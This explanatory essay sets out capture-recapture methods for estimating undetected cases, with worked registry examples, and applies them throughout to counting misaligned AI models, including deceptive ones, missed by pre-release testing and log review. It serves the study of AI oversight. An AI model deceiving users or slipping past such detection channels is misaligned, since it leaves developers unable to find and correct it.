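# Estimating how many cases went undetected, and whether the methods work for misaligned AI models

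## Why detected cases alone cannot show how many were missed

Capture-recapture is a family of statistical methods for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. The methods began in the study of fish and wildlife, and statisticians now apply them to people who inject drugs, deaths in war, software faults and articles that a literature search missed. The population, whose size is written N, is all the cases of a defined kind in a defined place and period, detected or not. Misaligned AI models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer or user did not intend, pose the same problem. A developer can count the ones it has caught, but that count does not show how many it has missed.

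Suppose a search finds 50 cases. The total would be 60 if the search caught five in every six cases, or 5,000 if it caught one in a hundred. In *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) express the total as the number of detected cases divided by the probability that a case is detected. The list of detected cases provides only the first of these numbers. A longer list would not help, because a count that doubles to 100 the next year could mean that there are twice as many cases, or that a better search found more of the same number.

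Studying the detected cases more closely does not show how many were missed, because the missing cases cannot appear in the data, as Fewster (2015) notes of animals that were never seen. The number of distinct cases on record is typically only a lower estimate of the total (Worthington, McCrea and colleagues, 2021, *How ideas from ecological capture-recapture models may inform multiple systems estimation analyses*). For example, Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists of people killed in the Gaza Strip between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 and estimated 59,441 deaths (95 percent confidence interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26 percent more than the official figure.

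Telling a population of 60 from one of 5,000 takes other information, which can come from three places. One is the overlap between sources. A source is any process that produces a list of detected cases, such as a disease register, an inspector, a test or a monitoring system, and the overlap is the cases that two or more sources both detected. Suppose two equally good sources, working separately, found the 50 cases between them. In a population of 60, each would have found about 36, and about 21 cases would be on both lists. In a population of 5,000, each would have found about 25, and the lists would most likely have no case in common. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, wanted to check how many relevant papers a literature search had missed, but they point out that using overlap in this way suits any search for a finite number of items by two or more people.

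Security researchers measure a form of overlap called the rediscovery rate, which is the share of discovered vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) that another party also discovers within a stated period.

Another way is to plant a known number of cases and see how many the search finds. If it finds 17 of 20, the smaller population is more likely, provided the planted cases are about as hard to find as the real ones. The last way is to examine a random sample thoroughly. If the cases are among 100,000 items, a sample of 1,000 should turn up about 50 cases in the larger population and one or none in the smaller.

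### A table with an empty cell

Two sources sort every case in the population into four groups. In the example below, source A detected 30 cases and source B detected 32. Both sources detected 12 of the same cases, so together they detected 50 distinct cases.

| | B detected | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| **A detected** | 12 | 18 |
| **A missed** | 20 | ? |

The cell with the question mark is the missing cell, the unknown number of cases that no source detected. Ecologists often write the four groups as capture histories. *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025) uses {1,1} for an animal caught on both occasions, {1,0} for one caught only on the first, and {0,0} for animals missed both times, which no one can observe. The other three groups can be counted, so estimating N means estimating the size of the {0,0} group.

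A source's detection probability is the chance that it detects a given case. It can't be calculated from that source's list alone, but it can be estimated by checking how many cases on the other source's list it also detected. Source B detected 12 of the 30 cases on A's list, or 40 percent. If B also detected 40 percent of the cases that A missed, then the 20 other cases B detected were among 50 that A missed. The remaining 30 belong in the missing cell, and N is 30 + 50, or 80.

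The population estimate of 80 depends on the assumption that the two sources are independent, meaning that detection by one does not change the chance of detection by the other. The three counts cannot confirm this. If the missing cell were zero, B would have detected every case that A missed. If it were 4,950, making the population 5,000, B would have detected only 0.4 percent of the cases that A missed, compared with 40 percent of the cases on A's list. That would be unusual, but the counts do not rule it out. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) gives the algebraic reason. Three counts can determine at most three unknown quantities, and a model of two independent sources already has three, so the counts cannot also determine a term that measures dependence.

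### Where the methods came from

According to Worthington and colleagues, John Graunt applied this reasoning to the population of London in the 1660s, and Laplace applied it to that of France in the 1780s. Textbooks mostly call the simplest version the Petersen or Lincoln-Petersen estimator, after two later scientists. C. G. Johannes Petersen was a Danish fisheries biologist who studied plaice in the Limfjord, and Frederick Lincoln used returned bird bands to estimate duck numbers in 1930.

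It is not clear that Petersen used the estimator named after him. Krebs (2021) credits him with realising that tagging could be used to estimate the size of a population, but a review from the period, Holt's *Remarks on Dr. Petersen's Report of the Danish Biological Station for 1895*, describes a different use of the marks. In 1895 a state-aided scheme moved more than 80,000 young plaice from the North Sea into the inner waters of the fjord, some of them marked with holes in their fins. Holt reports that Petersen used the share of marked fish in later catches to show that nearly all the plaice in those waters had come there by boat, and that he estimated the density of fish from the area each haul of the net had covered. Goudie and Goudie (2007), in *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, examined the claim that he never used the estimator and traced its modern use to fisheries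 work in the early twentieth century. Knut Dahl, who did use marks to estimate trout stocks in small lakes, gave Petersen's plaice experiment as his starting point in a passage quoted in *A Note on the History of Mark-Recapture Population Estimates* (1965).

The same arithmetic works for people as for animals, with a name in a register replacing the tag and a second register replacing the second catch. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) dates the first use of the simple model on a human population to Chandra Sekar and Deming in 1949. They estimated birth and death rates, and how many births and deaths went unregistered. Epidemiologists began using the method in the late 1960s, with hospital records and disease notifications as their lists.

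A software testing guide from the US National Bureau of Standards describes Mills's 1972 proposal to insert known errors into a program, run the tests, and assume that the tests have caught the same share of the original errors as of the inserted ones. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced capture-recapture in 1992 for software inspections, in which reviewers look for faults early in development. This method uses the overlap between the faults that different reviewers find.

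### What to settle before calculating

Every number in a table like the one above depends on choices made beforehand, and a different choice can change the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

The first choice is what counts as a case. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, estimated how many people in Belgium had pertussis (whooping cough) in 2014. At the national reference centres, a case meant a patient with a positive culture, a positive genetic test or an antibody level above a fixed threshold. For invasive pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection, they kept only patients aged 50 or over, within a two-year window. Such rules ensure that the sources cover the same kind of case. They also keep out false alarms, which raise the estimate because a false alarm on one list rarely appears on the other, so it adds to the list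 without adding to the overlap. Webster and Kemp avoid this problem by assuming that both searchers have agreed that every paper they count is relevant.

Estimating how many misaligned models went undetected requires an explicit rule for which models count as misaligned. If one detection channel (a source that looks for misaligned models or their misbehaviour) lists every model that broke an instruction, and another lists only models that deceived their users, they sample different populations, so their overlap has no clear meaning.

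Choosing the unit to count is also harder for AI models than for plaice. A model consists of weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, and a company can run the same weights as thousands of copies at once. One misaligned model may therefore cause hundreds of incidents in a week, while another may cause none, perhaps because no user has given it an opportunity or because it has never been released.

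Suppose a review of deployment logs finds 30 incidents, users report 20 different ones, and all 50 trace back to one model. If we count incidents, the two sources have no overlap, which suggests that many more incidents went unnoticed. If we count models, both sources found the same one and the overlap is complete, though one case is far too few to support an estimate. Incidents are the better unit for estimating how much misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and models are the better unit for estimating how many need retraining or withdrawal. Counting copies of a model would suit neither purpose well, because a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. It may also make sense to count each combination of weights and the instructions and tools a deployer adds, because the same weights can behave well in one setting and badly in another.

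The period matters because populations change. Methods for a closed population assume that no case enters or leaves while the sources are collecting data. Deaths between two fixed dates easily meet this assumption because a death remains in the population once it has occurred. But people start and stop injecting drugs, and Worthington and colleagues observe that when lists of people who inject drugs cover a year or more, it becomes unclear whom the total includes. They suggest that it may be more realistic to estimate how many people belonged to the population at any point in the period. AI models are also released and retired quickly. If the period is a calendar year and log review begins in June, a model that its developer retired in April belongs to the population, but log review could not have detected it.

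The estimate also depends on the matching rule, which decides when two records refer to the same case. The Belgian lists had no common patient number, so Braeye and colleagues matched on postcode, gender and date of birth, and treated identical records more than 90 days apart as separate cases. A mistyped postcode hides a true match, and two patients who share all three details create a false one. If clerical errors hid 3 of the 12 matches in the table above, the population estimate would rise from 80 to about 107. *Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation* (2018), which deals with human rights violations, includes doubt about which records match in the uncertainty of the final figure. Records of AI models may be hard to match because they identify the same model in different ways. A pre-release test might record an internal version number, a log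 review the product name, and a user complaint only a screenshot and a date.

Finally, it matters whether a case stays in the population after someone finds it. Ecologists put a marked animal back so that the second sample can catch it, but a developer that finds a misaligned model before release has good reason to withhold it. Suppose that 100 misaligned models exist, and that pre-release testing catches 40, which the developer withholds. Log review then examines the 60 that went into use and detects half, or 30. The two lists have no cases in common, so a reader who knew only the lists might infer a vast hidden population, although only 30 models remain undetected. If all 100 had gone into use, log review would have detected about 50, including about 20 already on the first list. Without releasing the withheld models, a developer can keep their weights, run them in a simulated deployment,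 and apply the log-review procedure to the records. The resulting overlap would be informative only to the extent that the simulation gives models the same occasions to misbehave as real use would, and makes misbehavior equally hard for reviewers to notice.

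## Estimating the total from two overlapping sources

The estimate of 80 in the earlier example came from a general formula. Let n1 be the number of cases the first source detected, n2 the number the second source detected, and m the number in the overlap. The second source detected m of the n1 cases on the first list, so m / n1 estimates its detection probability. It also detected n2 of the N cases in the whole population, so its detection probability is n2 / N. If the second source was as likely to detect the cases that the first one missed as the cases that the first one found, these two fractions should be about equal:

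n2 / N = m / n1

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

The same reasoning gives the missing cell directly. Among the cases that the first source found, the second source's hits and misses stand in the ratio (in both) to (only in 1). Among the cases that the first source missed, they stand in the ratio (only in 2) to (missing). Independence makes the two ratios equal, so:

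missing cell = (only in 1) × (only in 2) / (in both)

In the earlier example this is 18 × 20 / 12, or 30. Adding the 50 detected cases gives 80, the same as 30 × 32 / 12. The two formulas always agree, but the one for the missing cell shows more clearly which counts matter. The missing cell is small when the overlap is large, and large when two long lists share few cases.

### Fatal injuries at work in Norway

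Researchers can rarely compare such an estimate with the cases that both sources missed. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland could do so in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (2022) because Norway had four registers of deaths from occupational injuries. They counted unintentional deaths between 2000 and 2003 among residents who worked in land-based industries. The labour inspectorate, which employers must notify of a fatal accident, had recorded 171 of these deaths. The national mortality register, which draws on death certificates, had recorded 141, and 98 deaths were in both.

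| | In mortality register | Not in mortality register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In inspectorate's register** | 98 | 73 | 171 |
| **Not in inspectorate's register** | 43 | ? | |
| **Total** | 141 | | N |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 171 × 141 / 98, or 246 deaths. The two registers together recorded 98 + 73 + 43 = 214, so the estimate implies that both missed 32. The second formula gives the same number, 73 × 43 / 98 = 32.

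The other two registers, which belonged to the public welfare administration and the private insurers, recorded compensation. Together they contained 32 deaths that were in neither of the first two registers: 25 only in the welfare register, 5 only in the insurers' register and 2 in both.

### Chapman's correction and the margin of error

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, even if every assumption holds. The overlap varies by chance, and because the estimate divides by it, losing a few shared cases raises the estimate more than gaining the same number lowers it. With lists of 30 and 32 cases, an overlap of 12 gives an estimate of 80. An overlap of 16 gives 60, which is 20 lower, but an overlap of 8 gives 120, which is 40 higher.

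In 1951 the statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a correction that removes most of this bias:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's correction amounts to adding 1 to the overlap when calculating the missing cell, which becomes (only in 1) × (only in 2) / (m + 1). *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker, 2023) compared the two formulas in 20,000 simulated studies of a population of 100. When the sources detected 35 and 30 percent of cases, the Lincoln-Petersen estimates averaged 106.0 and Chapman's averaged 100.4. When each source detected only 15 percent, Chapman's estimates averaged 92.3, so the correction can make estimates too low when the expected overlap is only two or three cases. Krebs, in Part One of his textbook, *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, describes Chapman's formula as unbiased if the two lists add up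 to more than N, and nearly unbiased if the overlap contains at least seven cases. The Norwegian data meet both conditions, and the correction barely changes the estimate, which becomes 172 × 142 / 99 − 1 = 245.7.

The variance of Chapman's estimate is:

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)² × (m + 2)]

For Norway, the variance is (172 × 142 × 73 × 43) / (99² × 100), or 78.2. The standard error is its square root, 8.8. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 228 to 263.

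That interval is symmetrical, whereas the errors are not. Schwarz adds that an estimate that is too low by chance usually comes with a standard error that is also too small, so the interval is narrowest when it most needs to be wide. A better interval works on a ratio scale. Rivest and Yauck (2023), in *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments*, give the formula for one that kept at least its promised 95 percent coverage in every test of an earlier simulation study. The calculation begins by adding 0.5 to each of the three observed counts, which makes them 98.5, 73.5 and 43.5. The missing cell is then 73.5 × 43.5 / 98.5, or 32.5. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of

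1/98.5 + 1/73.5 + 1/43.5 + 98.5 / (73.5 × 43.5)

which is 0.278. Multiplying 0.278 by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 1.73. Dividing and multiplying the missing cell by this factor gives 18.8 and 56.0. After adding the 214 known deaths and subtracting 0.5, the interval for N runs from 232 to 270.

Gjertsen and colleagues published a different interval, 216 to 279. They treated 246 as a count that follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of accidents in a period. Such an interval describes how much the number of deaths might vary between periods of equal danger. It does not measure uncertainty about the missing cell, because it depends only on the final estimate and would be the same whether the two sources shared 98 deaths or 9.

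### Whether the Norwegian result validates the method

Gjertsen and colleagues conclude that two overlapping sources "gave highly valid estimates of the total deaths". The agreement is evidence that the method was useful. It showed from two incomplete lists that the inspectorate had missed a large share of deaths, and the other registers confirmed that at least 75 were absent from its records. If those registers had contained 90 new deaths instead of 32, the estimate would have been too low.

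But this comparison can show only that an estimate is too low, not that it is high enough. If every record is a genuine case, the 246 deaths in the four registers are a minimum. If the true total was 265, the estimate and the combined registers would still agree perfectly, but both would be 19 short. This could easily happen, because a death that nobody recognises as work-related is likely to be missing from every register. For instance, the inspectorate was known to miss deaths in road traffic, and insurers sometimes reclassified such deaths as car insurance claims to get the family better compensation.

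The exact match was also partly luck. Even if every assumption holds, the interval above allows for anything from 18 to 56 missing deaths. The estimate also depends on which registers are compared. Gjertsen and colleagues made a second estimate from the inspectorate and the welfare administration, which had 158 deaths, 102 of them also in the inspectorate's register. This gives 171 × 158 / 102, or 265. Those two registers contained 227 distinct deaths, so the estimate implies that 38 were missing, but the other two registers contained only 19 more. Either the second estimate was too high or 19 deaths were in none of the four registers, and we can't tell which from the data.

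Their breakdown of all 246 deaths by register makes it possible to calculate the estimate for every pair.

| Registers | First list | Second list | In both | Estimate of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate and mortality | 171 | 141 | 98 | 246 |
| Inspectorate and welfare | 171 | 158 | 102 | 265 |
| Mortality and welfare | 141 | 158 | 85 | 262 |
| Inspectorate and insurers | 171 | 50 | 32 | 267 |
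| Mortality and insurers | 141 | 50 | 29 | 243 |
| Welfare and insurers | 158 | 50 | 20 | 395 |

Five of the six estimates lie between 243 and 267, which is close for lists this incomplete, and the sixth is 395. The lowest, 243, must be too low because it is below the number of deaths already on record. Gjertsen and colleagues left the insurers' register out of their estimates because it covered only about 80 percent of the market, and 50 to 60 percent in high-risk industries. They also note that insurers may have filed some claims under the name of a bereaved relative, which would hide matches with other registers.

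Their own models of three registers combined (the inspectorate, mortality and welfare registers) suggest that a few deaths are still missing. These registers held 241 deaths. One model, which assumed independence, estimated that all three had missed another 14, and a second, which allowed for dependence between pairs, estimated 10. The insurers' register supplied 5 of these, leaving between 5 and 9 deaths in no register. The true total was therefore probably somewhat above 246. The agreement among most of the pairs gives little reason to think it was twice as large, unless all the registers missed the same kinds of death.

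### The four assumptions

Zult and colleagues list four standard assumptions behind the two-source estimate. Each can fail in a way that moves the result in a predictable direction.

| Assumption | How it fails | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population | Cases enter and leave between the two searches | Too high |
| Correct matching | Records of one case do not match | Too high |
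| | Records of different cases match | Too low |
| Equal detectability within a source | The same cases are easy for both sources to detect | Too low |
| | Cases that are easy for one source are hard for the other | Too high |
| Independence | Detection by one source makes detection by the other more likely | Too low |
| | Detection by one source makes detection by the other less likely | Too high |

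The estimate is inflated when members leave and others arrive between the two sources. For example, a population has 100 members, and the first source lists 50 of them. Before the second source begins, 20 members leave and 20 new ones arrive, so about 40 of the 50 listed members remain. The second source also detects half of those present, so it lists 50 members, including 20 from the first list. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 20, or 125, which is more than the 100 members present at either time and the 120 who were ever present.

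A short study period reduces this problem. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, collected its data over two days, and even then a few children probably entered or left the area. Deaths do not leave the population, but in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, strict anonymity rules made it almost impossible to check whether records had been matched correctly.

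The third assumption, that every case has the same chance of detection, needs to hold for only one of the two sources. A hospital register that over-represents patients who live nearby can still produce a sound estimate if the second source is a random sample of the whole population. Unequal chances of detection bias the estimate when they are correlated across the two sources.

Independence is often doubtful for practical reasons. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers. A doctor who recognises the disease may therefore put the patient on both lists, and one who overlooks it may leave the patient off both. Gjertsen and colleagues expected similar dependence in Norway, where the police work with the inspectorate on fatal accidents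 and also deal with the doctors who certify the deaths, but their test found no significant dependence between the registers.

### What ten errors would do

Norwegian records were unusually easy to match because all four registers used the same 11-digit identity number. Gjertsen and colleagues corrected the few incomplete numbers using the population register. But if clerical errors had prevented 10 of the 98 matches between the inspectorate and the mortality register, the overlap would have fallen to 88, while the lists would still have contained 171 and 141 records. The estimate would then have risen to 171 × 141 / 88, or 274.

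Those ten errors add 28 deaths to the estimate in two ways. Ten people are now counted twice, so the number of apparently distinct deaths rises from 214 to 224. The smaller overlap also makes both registers look less thorough, so the missing cell grows from 32 to 50. Ten false matches would do the reverse, raising the overlap to 108 and reducing the estimate to 223. The two kinds of error cancel out only if they are about equally common. Strict matching rules tend to miss true matches, which raises the estimate, and loose rules tend to create false ones, which lowers it.

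A false positive is a record that does not belong to the population. If the mortality register had contained ten extra false records, none of them in the inspectorate's register, the estimate would be 171 × 151 / 98, or 263. Each false record adds about 1.7 deaths to the estimate, because the formula counts the record itself and also increases the estimated number of deaths that both registers missed. If both registers had contained the same ten false records, the estimate would rise only to 181 × 151 / 108, or 253.

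Records outside the definition of a case have the same effect, even when they are accurate. The inspectorate had originally recorded 183 deaths, but 12 of the people lived abroad and so could not appear in the mortality register. That register originally listed 162 work deaths, including 21 outside land-based industries. If Gjertsen and colleagues had kept all these records and found no further matches, their estimate would have been 183 × 162 / 98, or about 303.

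### Very small overlaps, and none

Matching errors matter most when there are few matches. Youkee, Soley-Bori and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*, compared two sources in and around Freetown, Sierra Leone. A hospital register recorded 345 fatal strokes. A household study, in which doctors assigned causes of death by verbal autopsy (a standard questionnaire about the illness), recorded 46. Only 4 people were in both. Chapman's formula gives 346 × 47 / 5 − 1, or 3,251 deaths, with a published interval of 809 to 5,694. The ratio-scale interval used above for Norway would be about 1,600 to 9,000.

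The four matches were uncertain. Spellings and reported ages vary widely in Sierra Leone, and in another national database the 20 most common surnames covered about 74 percent of records. Youkee and colleagues therefore recalculated, assuming they had found only half of the true matches. Raising the overlap from 4 to 8 cut the estimate to 1,806, and also allowing for errors in the verbal autopsies cut it to 1,268. The study sampled 2.5 percent of households in the area, so multiplying its 46 deaths by 40 gives a rough check on these estimates. The result, 1,840, is much closer to the corrected figures than to 3,251, although with so few matches, chance could also explain the gap.

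Youkee and colleagues also estimate that the hospital register captured 10.6 percent of fatal strokes, with an interval of 9.6 to 11.7 percent. That range is far too narrow, because it treats the estimated total of 3,251 as known. Under their own interval for the total, the register's coverage could be anywhere from 6 to 43 percent.

When the two sources don't overlap, the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero and the estimate is infinite, but Chapman's formula still gives a finite one. If the two Norwegian registers had shared no deaths, Chapman's estimate would be 172 × 142 / 1 − 1, or 24,423, with a standard error of about 17,200 and a symmetrical interval that extends below zero. This estimate depends heavily on the 1 added to the overlap, so it is weak evidence of the population's size.

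Schwarz describes another approach, which finds the population sizes at which two lists could plausibly share no cases. For lists of 171 and 141, the chance of no overlap is one half when N is about 35,000, with 95 percent limits of about 6,700 and 950,000. Schwarz doubts that such an imprecise estimate has much practical use, but the lower limit is somewhat informative, because two independent lists of this length would be very unlikely to share no cases if the population were only a few thousand. This reasoning assumes that the lists could have overlapped, which is impossible if a developer withholds every misaligned model that it catches before release.

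## When sources depend on each other

Two-source estimates assume independence, but a case detected by one source is often more or less likely to be detected by the other. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) give examples of both in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*. A person who seeks medical care may also be more likely to seek social services, while two clinics that exclude each other's districts will share few patients no matter how many people they both miss.

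The dependence odds ratio measures how strong the effect is. It is the odds of detection by one source among cases the other found, divided by the odds among cases the other missed. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the example with 50 detected cases, source B detected 12 of the cases on A's list and missed 18, so the first odds are 12 to 18. Among the cases that A missed, B detected 20 and missed an unknown number. Dividing the first odds by the second gives:

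dependence odds ratio = (in both) × (missing) / [(only in 1) × (only in 2)]

Solving for the missing cell gives:

missing cell = dependence odds ratio × (only in 1) × (only in 2) / (in both)

Without the odds ratio, this is the formula for independent sources, so the true number of cases that every source missed is the independence estimate, here 30, multiplied by the odds ratio.

| Dependence odds ratio | Share B detected of the cases A missed | Missing cell | N |
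|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 15 | 65 |
| 1 | 40% | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 25% | 60 | 110 |
| 4 | 14% | 120 | 170 |

If the sources are positively dependent (a ratio above 1), assuming independence makes the estimate of missed cases too low. With a true ratio of 2, for example, the sources missed 60 cases, but the estimate is 30. Negative dependence makes the estimate too high, so with a true ratio of 0.5, the same estimate of 30 is twice the actual number.

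All four rows fit the counts from the two lists exactly, so those counts cannot show which row is right. If every count were a thousand times larger, the margin of error within each row would shrink, but we still could not tell which row to choose.

Dependence matters most when the sources have missed most of the population. For the Norwegian inspectorate and mortality register, an odds ratio of 2 would raise the estimated number of cases missed by both from 32 to 64, but the total only from 246 to 278. For the two Freetown lists of stroke deaths, which barely overlapped, the same odds ratio would raise the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from about 3,970 to 7,550.

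### What a third source adds

A third source provides some evidence about dependence between the first two. For cases on the third list, researchers can fill in all four cells of the two-source table, including the number of cases that both of the first two sources missed, so they can calculate the odds ratio directly. For cases not on the third list, that number is still unknown.

It also sets a minimum for the odds ratio. In Norway, the compensation registers contained as many extra deaths as the independence assumption had implied. If all those records were genuine, the odds ratio between the inspectorate and the mortality register was at least 1. It doesn't set a maximum, because further deaths may be missing from every register.

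Statisticians usually analyse three or more lists with a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms. Let x1 be 1 if source 1 detected a case and 0 if it did not, and define x2 and x3 in the same way. For three sources the full model is:

log(expected count) = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b3·x3 + c12·x1·x2 + c13·x1·x3 + c23·x2·x3 + d·x1·x2·x3

In the missing cell every x is 0, so a is the logarithm of the number we want. The c and d terms are called interactions. The dependence odds ratio between sources 1 and 2 is exp(c12) among cases that source 3 missed and exp(c12 + d) among cases that it detected. So the three-way interaction d measures how much the dependence between two sources differs according to whether the third detected the case.

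The model has eight unknown terms, but three lists provide only seven counts, so analysts conventionally set d, the highest-order interaction, to zero. This assumes that the odds ratio between two sources, which can be measured among cases on the third source's list, is the same among cases missing from that list. With only two lists, the highest-order interaction is c12, so the same convention assumes that the sources are independent.

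*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) calls such a choice an identifying assumption because it links unobserved cases to observed ones. Analysts cannot test it with the lists. They often also drop some of the c terms to narrow the margin of error. Those further restrictions affect the observed cells, so analysts can use the counts to reject them.

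### Four totals for drug users in England

In *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014), Jones, Hickman and colleagues show how much the identifying assumption can matter. They studied people aged 15 to 64 in England who used opiates or crack cocaine between April 2009 and March 2010. Their three lists covered community drug treatment, arrests for possession, and probation, and together contained 192,551 people.

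| In treatment | Arrested | On probation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,868 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3,123 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 21,633 |
| Yes | No | No | 147,049 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 349 |
| No | Yes | No | 4,491 |
| No | No | Yes | 14,038 |
| No | No | No | ? |

Suppose first that arrest and probation were independent among people who were not in treatment. The last four rows then form an ordinary two-source table, and the missing cell is:

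4,491 × 14,038 / 349 = about 180,600

Adding the 192,551 known people gives a total of about 373,200.

The conventional assumption uses the people in treatment to estimate the dependence between arrest and probation. Their odds ratio is:

(1,868 × 147,049) / (3,123 × 21,633) = 4.07

If the ratio was the same among people who were not in treatment, the missing cell is 4.07 times as large, or about 734,500, and the total is about 927,000.

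Two more estimates come from assuming independence between a different pair of lists, each time among people who were not on the third.

| Identifying assumption | Missing cell | Total | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 | 285,900 to 290,100 |
| Arrest and probation independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 | 354,400 to 394,200 |
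| Treatment and arrest independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 | 394,500 to 414,000 |
| No three-way interaction | 734,500 | 927,000 | 840,700 to 1,024,800 |

None of the intervals overlap. Each one accounts for chance variation in the counts but not for uncertainty about its assumption. With nearly 200,000 people on the lists, an interval looks precise even if its assumption is badly wrong.

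Analysts cannot choose between these four models using the scores they often rely on, such as the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. All four models have seven terms and reproduce all seven counts exactly, so they have the same score, 88. They differ only in their estimates for the eighth cell, which has no count to compare them with.

A poor fit does not show that an estimate is wrong, either. Jones and colleagues also fitted a simpler model that assumed arrest and probation were independent among people in treatment as well as among everyone else. Its score is far worse, at 1,940, but it gives the same estimate for the missing cell, 180,600. The poor fit comes entirely from the people in treatment, whose counts are not used to calculate the missing cell.

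Standard practice would have selected the highest estimate, 927,000, because every model with fewer than seven terms fitted badly and the convention excludes any model with a three-way interaction. That estimate is more than three times the one published earlier, and it implies that 2.7 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine. Jones and colleagues reject it because it conflicts with other evidence, including surveys of how many users are in treatment and the number of drug-related deaths. When a fourth list, of people in prison, was added, the best-fitting model gave an even higher estimate of 1,614,000.

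The odds ratio formula can also show how dependent the sources would have to be to give a more believable total. For a total of 300,000, the missing cell would have to be about 107,400, or 0.6 times the independence estimate of 180,600. Among people not in treatment, those who had been arrested would then have been less likely than others to be on probation. Jones and colleagues expected the opposite, since someone who commits one offence is more likely to commit another. If they are right, either the total was well above 300,000 or some other problem, such as missed matches between records, made the overlap of 349 people too small.

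### Referral between sources

Some of the dependence in the English data probably came from referral, in which one source passes a case to another or prompts it to look. Courts put some people arrested for possession on probation, and the criminal justice system sends some drug users to treatment. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured" and compare referral to netting some fish, setting a few aside, and including those few in the second catch. Counting those few again provides no new evidence of how many fish there are.

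They expect referral to be common in medical data too. Paediatricians and ophthalmologists should refer children with congenital cataract to each other, so a large overlap between their lists may mostly reflect good practice. The same could happen if a developer's testers told its log reviewers which models to examine.

With two sources, referral makes the estimate too low. Suppose that 6 of the 12 cases on both lists in the first example are on B's list only because A referred them. B found the other 26 cases on its list by itself, including 6 that A also found, so the estimate becomes 30 × 26 / 6, or 130 instead of 80. If B would have found some of the referred cases anyway, 130 is too high.

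With three sources, the effect of referrals depends on which sources refer cases to which others. If source 1 refers a fixed share of its cases to source 3 and there are no other referrals, this creates an ordinary interaction between those two sources, which a log-linear model can include.

If sources 1 and 2 both refer cases to source 3, the conventional assumption fails. Jones and colleagues simulated this for a population of 200,000, with three sources that were independent before any referrals. Source 1 referred 20 percent of its cases to source 3, and source 2 referred 30 percent. These rates produce the following chances of being on source 3's list:

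- 20 percent for a case that neither of the other sources detected
- 36 percent for a case that only source 1 detected
- 44 percent for a case that only source 2 detected
- 55 percent for a case that both detected

Sources 1 and 2 would appear independent on that list only if the last figure were 36 × 44 / 20, or 79 percent. Cases that both sources detected are therefore scarcer on source 3's list than independence would predict, with an odds ratio of about 0.7. Among cases that are not on the list, the odds ratio is still 1. The conventional model applies the ratio of 0.7 to those cases too and estimates that 60,400 people were missing, when the true number was 86,595. A model that assumes independence only among cases not on source 3's list estimates 85,500.

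No log-linear model that seven counts can identify can represent a slightly more complicated pattern of dependence. In a second simulated population, detection by source 1 made detection by source 2 much less likely, detection by source 2 made detection by source 3 more likely, and source 3 referred a fifth of its cases to source 1. All eight terms of the full model are then needed, so setting any of them to zero is a mistake. The true number of cases missed by all three sources was 57,114. The four models that fitted perfectly gave estimates of 9,700, 38,300, 163,700 and 734,500, and none of their 95 percent intervals contained the true number. The model that assumed complete independence came within about 100 of it because its errors happened to cancel out, although it was wrong about every relationship and had the worst fit of the eleven models tried.

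Jones and colleagues did get the right answer, an estimate of 56,900 with an interval of 55,000 to 58,800. They replaced the log-linear terms with detection probabilities and a referral rate, which left seven unknowns for seven counts. But they knew which probabilities and referrals to include because they had designed the simulation. They could not have identified that model from the counts alone, since the four wrong ones fitted just as well.

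Jones and colleagues mainly advise choosing sources with less complicated relationships. Where that is impossible, they suggest recording who referred each case and when it reached each source, so that analysts can remove likely referrals before making an estimate. A source that examines randomly chosen cases avoids the problem, provided no other source influences which cases it selects or what it finds in them. The English data had no record of referrals, and Jones and colleagues were not confident in any of the four totals.

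### Reporting a range

Since the lists cannot supply the identifying assumption, a credible estimate has to show how much depends on it. The procedure has three steps:

1. State the assumption in terms that people who know the sources can judge.
2. Decide how far from the truth it could reasonably be, and recalculate the total across that range.
3. Report the whole interval, including the margin of error at each end.

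Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues did this for civilians killed in the Kosovo war between 20 March and 22 June 1999. Four lists recorded 4,400 deaths. The American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe each compiled one from interviews with refugees, and the fourth came from exhumation reports.

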